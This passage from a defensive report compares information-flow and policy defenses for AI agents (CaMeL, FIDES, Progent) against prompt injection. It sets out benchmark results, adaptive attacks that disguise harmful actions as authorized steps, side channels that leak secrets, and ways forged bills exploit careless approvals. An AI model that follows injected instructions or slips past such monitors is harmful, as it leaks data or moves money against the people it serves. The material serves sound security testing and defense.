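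A fixed program can still do harm if an outsider supplies one of its values, such as the recipient. The interpreter therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it. Here `date` came from an outside email and `anna` from the company's contact list. Before sending, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's rules, which might require that the recipient come from a trusted source and have permission to read the message. Both conditions hold, so the interpreter sends the email. If the employee had asked for a reply to "the address given in the email", an outsider would have supplied the recipient, and the interpreter would have blocked the call or asked her to approve it.

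Anna may still receive a false date, because CaMeL controls what the assistant does and where data goes, not whether the data is true.

### FIDES and Progent

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that also uses labels. Its main model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one, as an ordinary agent does, rather than writing the whole program in advance.

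Each label in FIDES has an integrity part, trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality part, the set of people who may read the data. When the assistant combines two pieces of data, the result gets the more restrictive label:

$$(T, \{\text{Anna, Ben, Carla}\}) \sqcup (U, \{\text{Ben, Carla, David}\}) = (U, \{\text{Ben, Carla}\})$$

The result is untrusted because part of it is, and only people who could read both originals may read it.

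Costa and colleagues give two example rules. A consequential tool call may go ahead only if trusted data led to it, and data may go only to people allowed to read it. The second rule alone doesn't stop injections, but it limits what they can leak.

Under the first rule, a single outside email in the model's input would block every consequential action after it. FIDES avoids this by storing such content in variables and showing the main model only the variables' names. The main model can pass a variable to a tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model answer a question about its contents. If the answer can only be yes or no, an outsider controls just one bit of what the main model reads, which the company's rules may allow.

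FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when it had suitable rules. Attacks got through when the rule checks were off, so hiding untrusted text wasn't enough by itself. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1.

Progent doesn't track where data came from. Its rules list the tool calls that the agent may make, with conditions on their arguments, such as "send Slack messages only to Alice", and its code blocks everything else. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and may propose changes after each tool result. Let $A(P)$ be the set of calls that the rules $P$ allow. New rules $P'$ take effect automatically only if

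$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

which means that they allow nothing new. A solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind, checks the condition. Any other change needs approval. An injection may therefore fool the model that writes the rules, but it can't add a permission unless somebody or something approves it. On AgentDojo, only 6% of changes needed approval.

Shi and colleagues report that Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, but in that test the system automatically approved every new permission, to represent a careless user. The solver's check therefore blocked nothing, and the 1.0% mostly reflects how well GPT-4o wrote the rules. The rate was 2.5% when the initial rules stayed fixed throughout the task. The rate was zero with a human reviewer, but Shi and colleagues assumed that the reviewer had strong security awareness and would reject malicious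 addresses.

### Fixed attacks and the June 2026 test

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks with no successful injections of the kind it covers, while an undefended agent solved 84%. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens. The drop in solved tasks and the extra tokens seem modest given the protection, but most published results for CaMeL, FIDES and Progent come from attacks that predate the defense. Narisetty and colleagues object that filters and trained models also looked strong on this kind of evidence until adaptive attacks broke 12 such defenses.

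Shi and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks on the part of Progent that updates its rules, which raised the attack success rate only slightly. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, which both ran the agent and wrote Progent's rules. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments and ran everything three times. Their adaptive attack disguised the harmful action as a routine, already authorized step so that the model would add it to the rules.

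| Environment | No defense, fixed attack | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse on average than the fixed one, probably more because of the attack itself than because of Progent. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the disguise also made the instruction less forceful, so the agent was less likely to follow it. The success counts are also small. In Slack, the fixed attack succeeded in about 4 of 40 cases per run and the adaptive one in about 2. No attack worked in Workspace, even without a defense, so those cases couldn't show whether Progent helped.

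The experiment tested Progent with one weak model and one handwritten attack template, and used no program to search for better wording. The paper isn't peer-reviewed, and it comes from LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on the same principle. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that Progent can withstand a capable attacker. It is good evidence that Progent can have substantial drawbacks, because Progent reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

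### A search against both systems

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger test, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each attack over six rounds. The only feedback it received was the number of times each version had worked. The table shows results for an older model and a newer one on 389 cases from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel environments. "Tasks" is the share of user tasks completed with no attack, and PIGuard is the filter from the earlier tests by Nasr and colleagues.

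| Defense | GPT-4o-mini: tasks | Fixed attack | Search | DeepSeek-v4-Flash: tasks | Fixed attack | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% | 89.5% | 22.6% | 16.5% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% | 45.6% | 0.0% | 10.5% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% | 78.9% | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

The search got past PIGuard easily but barely changed the results for Progent and CaMeL. This is the best evidence so far that rules in code are harder to defeat than a filter. (The search did worse than the fixed attack on the undefended agents partly because it had to return new text and couldn't reuse an old attack that already worked.)

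All of CaMeL's failures were in the travel environment. That environment includes two attacks that try to make the agent choose a different but legitimate hotel, and these may explain most or all of the failures. Shi and colleagues left both attacks out of their own tests because they consider such attacks outside Progent's scope.

With DeepSeek-v4-Flash, CaMeL completed only 38.6% of tasks, compared with 89.5% for the undefended agent. This is far below CaMeL's 77% in the earlier test, which used a different model and a different selection of tasks. CaMeL needs a model that can write a correct program before seeing any data, so how much it reduces task completion probably depends heavily on the model.

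Progent did badly on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks in coding, shopping and everyday life. With GPT-4o-mini, it reduced the share of tasks completed from 46.7% to 6.7%, yet the fixed attack still succeeded in 15.2% of cases and the search in 12.7%. Ma and colleagues didn't run CaMeL on AgentDyn because it would have needed extensive handwritten rules for each environment. The benchmark's developers had reported that CaMeL completed no tasks there with any model they tried.

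These results don't show what a well-informed attacker could do. The attacker in *AutoDojo* didn't know which defense it faced and had only six rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran each test once. To save money, they searched for attacks on Progent with a different model writing its rules, so an attacker who practiced against the real configuration might do better. They also developed ROPE, a competing system that checks where sensitive arguments came from. *INFUSE* (October 2026), a benchmark, tests Progent and a simplified gate in the style of CaMeL on five models, but limits its conclusions to its own command-line versions.

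### Wrong labels

A monitor that relies on labels will enforce the wrong rule if a label is wrong. Most of these systems treat whatever the user types as trusted, including a stranger's email that the user pastes into a request. Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted. Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, which isn't safe when an outside provider writes them.

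The tester should follow a piece of hostile text through the system and check that it is still labeled "untrusted" at each step. She can paste it into a request, have a colleague forward it, save it in a note and have another agent pass it on. She should also delete a label and confirm that the monitor refuses the action.

### Rules written by a model

Progent's code can enforce a rule perfectly even when the rule is bad. In tests on ASB, another agent benchmark, most of the remaining failures involved harmful tools that the model allowed because their names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful ones. Handwritten rules reduced the attack success rate on ASB to zero, but the researchers had information about which tools to trust that a company might not have.

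Vague requests make this worse. If the employee asks the assistant to "do everything on my to-do list", nobody can write narrow rules until the assistant has read the list, and an outsider may have added to it. Ma and colleagues found that undefended agents were much easier to attack on such requests. Progent usually kept the attack success rate low, but with DeepSeek-v4-Flash the search succeeded in 5 of 24 such cases, compared with 18 of 389 cases overall.

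Without running any attack, a tester can collect the rules that the model writes for typical requests and look for permissions that the requests didn't need. She should make some of the requests deliberately vague. Then she should try to reach the attacker's goal using only calls that the rules already allow. For example, if the assistant may send mail to any supplier, an attacker with a supplier's account doesn't need a new permission. Narisetty and colleagues didn't test this kind of attack, but they name it as the next one to try.

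### Side channels

Data can also leak through what the assistant does, even if no message contains it. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to check a supplier's website only if the company owes that supplier more than €100,000. The web request contains no invoice data, so the labels permit it. But the supplier can see whether the visit happened and learn something about the debt.

FIDES guarantees a property called explicit secrecy, which doesn't cover this case. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be two versions of the company's data that look the same to an outsider, and let $g$ be the effect of one particular series of tool calls. Explicit secrecy requires that the results also look the same to him:

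$$d_1 =_L d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_L g(d_2)$$

The formula compares the same series of calls on both versions, but in the example the secret determines *which* calls the assistant makes, so $g$ differs. Costa and colleagues decided against a stronger guarantee because it would forbid almost every publicly visible action after the assistant had read something secret.

The CaMeL paper demonstrates two side channels in its own system, one of which relies on an error that an attacker can trigger. Each leak may reveal only one bit, but 20 bits can distinguish about a million possibilities.

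To look for side channels, the tester makes two copies of the mailbox that differ in only one secret, such as the size of a debt. She runs the same request on both several times and compares everything an outsider could observe, including the order and number of calls, their timing and any error messages. A consistent difference means the secret is leaking, even if the monitor allowed every call.

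### Approvals

When the rules can't determine whether to allow an action, these systems usually ask the user to approve it. This happens most often when the action depends on outside text, such as when an employee asks the assistant to pay the bill in an email. The account number comes from the bill, so CaMeL can't treat it as trusted. If the employee approves every payment without looking, the monitor gives no protection against a forged bill.

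The tester should therefore count how many approval requests employees get in an ordinary working day and measure how often real employees approve a harmful one. She should also vary what the screen shows, because an employee who sees only "Pay €1,200 to this account?" has no reason to refuse. A better prompt would warn that "This account number comes from an outside email and differs from the one on file." The monitor can produce the first half of that warning from the label. Shi and colleagues didn't measure any of this, since they assumed how their careful and careless reviewers would behave.

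### Harm through text alone

A monitor that checks tool calls does not stop the assistant from writing a false summary. CaMeL and Progent both exclude from their scope attacks that only change what the assistant writes, so neither stops the forged letter about the supplier's bank account, because the employee makes the payment herself.

The tester can switch on the monitor and reuse the planted documents from a retrieval test. She should record what employees would do after reading the answer, because a wrong account number matters far more than a wrong date for the office party. She should also check whether the assistant shows where each important fact came from, since the monitor's labels may already contain that information.

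### Structure and learned defenses

Narisetty and colleagues argue that only structure outside the model can be a sound basis for security, and they cite SQL injection as a precedent. Ma and colleagues add that attackers can always adapt to a filter. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine configurations, every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked secrets. When application code checked every response, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. Code is well suited to this task, though, because it can search a response for a secret that the company already knows.

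One reason to keep learned defenses is that structural defenses handle some tasks badly. Costa and colleagues distinguish requests that need the same tool calls whatever the data contains, such as "Send my last three emails to Anna", from requests whose tool calls depend on the data, such as "do the tasks in my to-do list". CaMeL and FIDES work well for the first group. For the second, the company has to refuse the request, ask the employee or let untrusted text influence the action. If it lets untrusted text influence the action, it needs a model that usually ignores injections. The poor results on AgentDyn suggest that the second group is too important to leave out.

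Learned defenses also help when code and a model protect the same action. In tests by Shi and colleagues, attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against a version of MetaSecAlign alone and 0.3% of the time with Progent added. The tests used fixed attacks, so the exact figures may not hold against an adaptive attacker.

The argument for enforcing rules outside the model is stronger, but only for actions the company can describe in advance. The company knows which partners may receive invoices, so code should enforce that list, and no model should be able to override it. It can't write a similar rule to decide whether a summary is honest or a new task on Anna's list is reasonable. For those judgments it still depends on a model that attackers can sometimes fool, but it can limit the damage by withholding the tools that send mail or move money while the assistant does that work.
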